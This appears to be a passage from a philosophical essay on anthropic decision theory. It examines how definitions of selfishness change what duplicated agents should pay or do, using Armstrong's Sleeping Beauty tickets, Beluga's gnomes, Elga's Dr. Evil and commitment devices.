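Stuart Armstrong's work on copies shows how much can depend on the definition of "selfish". He studied the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which a woman wakes up once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and a drug makes her forget the first awakening. In the duplication version, a machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. It creates one person after heads and two after tails, in separate, identical rooms. Each person can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Nobody can tell whether anyone else exists,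 so after tails both people will make the same decision.

Philosophers usually ask how confident each person should be that the coin landed tails. One side says 1/2. The other says 2/3, because two of the three people who might be waking up are in the tails world. Armstrong set the probabilities aside and asked what each kind of person should pay. If a ticket costs *x*, someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing expects buying to be worth

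½(−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2,

so she should buy at any price below £2/3, or about 67p. People who care only about making paperclips should do the same. Someone who cares about average wellbeing doesn't count the gain after tails twice, so she should pay only up to 50p.

For selfish people, Armstrong had to specify who would have counted as "me" if the coin had landed differently. He named the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates one of them, with equal probability for each, and if it lands tails, it creates both. The table shows the possibilities from Sleeping Beauty's perspective.

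| What Sleeping Beauty values | Heads, she exists | Heads, Snow White exists | Tails, both exist | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's total wellbeing | −*x* | −*x* | 2 − 2*x* | 67p |
| Everyone's average wellbeing | −*x* | −*x* | 1 − *x* | 50p |
| Herself, defined physically | −*x* | 0 | 1 − *x* | 67p |
| Herself, defined psychologically | −*x* | −*x* | 1 − *x* | 50p |

On the physical definition, the egoist does not care about Snow White's loss after heads. On the psychological definition, whoever exists after heads is a version of the egoist, because that person would have exactly the same mind. On both definitions, the other person in the tails world is someone else.

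The price a selfish person should pay was in dispute from the beginning. Armstrong's method normally lets an agent commit her later copies to a plan, but he excluded selfish copies from this rule because they want different things. In *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, Armstrong (2011) instead argued by analogy that a selfish buyer should pay 50p, the same as somebody who cares about the average, because the two gain and lose exactly the same amounts in each world.

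A writer called Beluga disagreed in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*. Beluga imagined a gnome sitting in each of the two rooms before the toss, ready to take on the goals of any human who appears there. Each gnome has four equally likely prospects, since it could be in either room and the coin could land either way. It sees a human in three of them, and the coin has landed tails in two of those three. A gnome who sees a human should therefore advise her to pay up to two-thirds of the prize, and Beluga saw no reason why a selfish human shouldn't take this advice.

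Beluga later argued the opposite in the discussion of that post, saying that an egoist could care about the money in this room only because he is in it. If the coin had landed differently, somebody else might have been there, and the egoist is no more connected to that person than to the one next door. He would still pay Omega, because the man who would have won $10,000 shares his past, while the people the machine could have created share no past with each other. Beluga wondered whether there were two coherent kinds of selfishness. Armstrong admitted that his analogy had compared only people who exist, while the gnome case also involves what people want for worlds in which they don't exist, and his 2017 paper gives both prices.

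The lower price comes with an instability of its own. Suppose the ticket pays £1 after heads instead, and that the one person created after heads is always in Room 1. Someone asks a selfish woman what she would do if she learned that she was in Room 1 and could buy this ticket for 60p. She reasons that after tails there is only half a chance that she is the one in Room 1 who has to pay. Leaving out the coin's factor of ½, which doesn't affect the decision, buying is worth

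(1 − *x*) − *x*/2 = 1 − 3*x*/2,

or 0.1 at this price, so she agrees to buy. Then she learns that she really is in Room 1. After tails, the whole cost would now be hers, and buying is worth (1 − *x*) − *x* = 1 − 2*x*, or −0.2. She refuses.

Armstrong gave this example himself, after a question from Dai. He said such a person must either stick to her earlier plan or risk losing money to anyone who trades with her before and after. Dai called the solution reflectively inconsistent. In the later paper, Armstrong wrote that selfishness "is not a stable concept", because agents who could change their definition of it would have a motive to do so.

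That conclusion is too broad, because the ticket doesn't show that every definition of "me" is unstable. Under the physical definition, the ticket that paid after tails was worth 67p, and a woman who used that definition would pay the same after learning her room, provided that a lone person was equally likely to be in either room. The ticket does show that an egoist has to say more about what he means by "me" than he expected.

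### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

A selfish person can also change his plans because of a duplicate he doesn't care about at all. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga 2004), Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battlestation on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, writes to tell him that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences are exactly like Dr. Evil's, down to reading the same letter. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him otherwise.

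Elga argues that Dr. Evil should surrender even if he doesn't care what happens to duplicates. Dr. Evil knows that two people are having exactly his present experience, and he can't tell which of them he is. Elga concludes that he should think it just as likely that he is Dup as that he is Dr. Evil. If he is Dup and doesn't surrender, he himself will be tortured.

To defend the equal odds, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads. After heads they wake only Al, and after tails they wake only the duplicate. Al gave heads a 10 per cent chance before he fell asleep. Someone with his memories was certain to wake either way, so whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads a 10 per cent chance. Elga then argues that the answer should be the same if both men wake and one of them learns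 only that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. He can reach 10 per cent only if he first thought he was equally likely to be either man.

Someone who trusts memory will object that the man who wakes has learned something, because he remembers being Al and can conclude that he is Al and that the coin landed heads. Elga answers that Al could have predicted that whoever woke up would say this, even the duplicate. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects the equal odds because he thinks such principles confuse risk, where a person knows the odds, with uncertainty, where he doesn't.

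Dr. Evil may have to surrender even if Weatherson is right. Let *p* be the chance that he is Dup, *T* the badness of torture for him and *L* what he would lose by giving up his plans. He should surrender if

*pT* > (1 − *p*)*L*.

If torture is ten times as bad as giving up his plans, he should heed the letter whenever the chance that he is not on the moon is above 1 in 11. He doesn't need an exact figure, because he should ignore the letter only if he is very confident that he is on the moon.

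Dr. Evil doesn't have to care about Dup to have a reason to surrender. If the Defense Force told him that he was the one on the moon, he would have no selfish reason to surrender, even though Dup would still face torture. Someone who cared about both of them would surrender even then. So a selfish agent who protects his duplicate may be doing so only because he might be the duplicate.

The same is true in Dai's case if the copies have to decide early. Suppose the clinic asks both copies, before either knows who will get the choice, what she would do with it. They are exactly alike, so they will give the same answer. If they would keep the 1 unit, each can expect 1/2, and if they would give the other copy 2 units, each can expect 1. Two copies who cared nothing for each other would therefore both say they would give. They disagree only once one of them sees the screen.

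Elga was uncomfortable that his principle could make the fate of the Earth depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, all with experiences like his own and all facing torture if they *did* surrender. On reading the letter, he would think that he was probably one of those brains and refuse to surrender. The Defense Force could have answered with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions.

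### Changing one's mind without contradicting oneself

Dr. Evil and Ann can each expect their preferences to change, but that doesn't make the preferences inconsistent. Before two friends toss a coin for the last concert ticket, both want the winner to have it. After the toss, the loser would rather have it himself. He hasn't contradicted himself, because he held the first preference before he knew the result and the second afterwards.

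Ann's case is similar. She and the chooser both value the good of everyone who continues from the person at the centre, but two people continue from Ann and only one from the chooser. Each centre has its own ranking, and each ranking is internally consistent. Dai's case therefore doesn't support McFadzean's claim that egoism is incoherent.

Unstable preferences can still leave the copies with less. Suppose the clinic sells Ann a lock that will stop the chooser from keeping the 1 unit. It costs 0.2 units, which the two copies will pay between them. After the copying, the clinic offers the chooser a key for 0.5 units. She buys it because she would rather have the remaining 0.5 than nothing. The copies end up with 0.3 units between them, instead of the 1 unit they would have had if nobody had bought anything.

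Ann can avoid this by thinking ahead, since she has no reason to buy a lock from someone who will also sell the key. If she can find a lock that nobody can open, the copies get 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 between them. Armstrong mentions several devices of this kind, such as leaving money in escrow or, like Ulysses, having oneself tied to the mast. These change what the chooser can do without changing her values. So Ann doesn't have to become another kind of agent, which Dai says she would want to do, and a binding legal agreement may be enough.

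A lawyer can't help with problems nobody foresaw. Omega explains its game after the coin has landed, and the people in Armstrong's puzzle don't exist until the machine has tossed the coin. Ann could prepare for surprises only by making her copies generally disposed to do whatever she would have wanted at noon today, and that would change their values after all.

An egoist could accept even this. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit pointed out that a theory about self-interest might imply that people should stop believing it, if they would be better off believing something else. He didn't think this made the theory false. If a pill would make Ann both generous and much happier, egoism would imply that she should take it. But rational egoism is also a claim about what each person has most reason to do. By that standard, a copy who gives away the 2 units is acting against reason, and does so because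 Ann arranged it.

### Values that would stay the same

If Ann does replace her value, she needs one that both copies can hold without disagreeing. She could write it in the description form, as the good of everyone who continues from the patient in bed four at noon on Tuesday. Both copies will satisfy this description, even after one of them has read the screen. The chooser will then give away the 2 units without a lock, and neither copy will want to change her values again.

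But neither copy will be an egoist, because the chooser gives no extra weight to herself. A commenter on Dai's post said that an agent could stably care about one particular individual's welfare, whether or not it was that individual. Another asked whether such an agent would still be selfish if the person it cared about were carrying it in a backpack.

Ann's copies have some reason to be grateful to her, because the description covers them both. Dr. Evil would probably choose a narrower description. If he had foreseen the letter, he could have fixed his value as the good of the man who built the battlestation, which would have protected him from the Defense Force. Surrendering could only harm that man if Dr. Evil did it, and would do nothing for him if Dup did. So both men would read the letter and carry on. Dup would share Dr. Evil's value, which would give him no reason to spare himself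 the torture.
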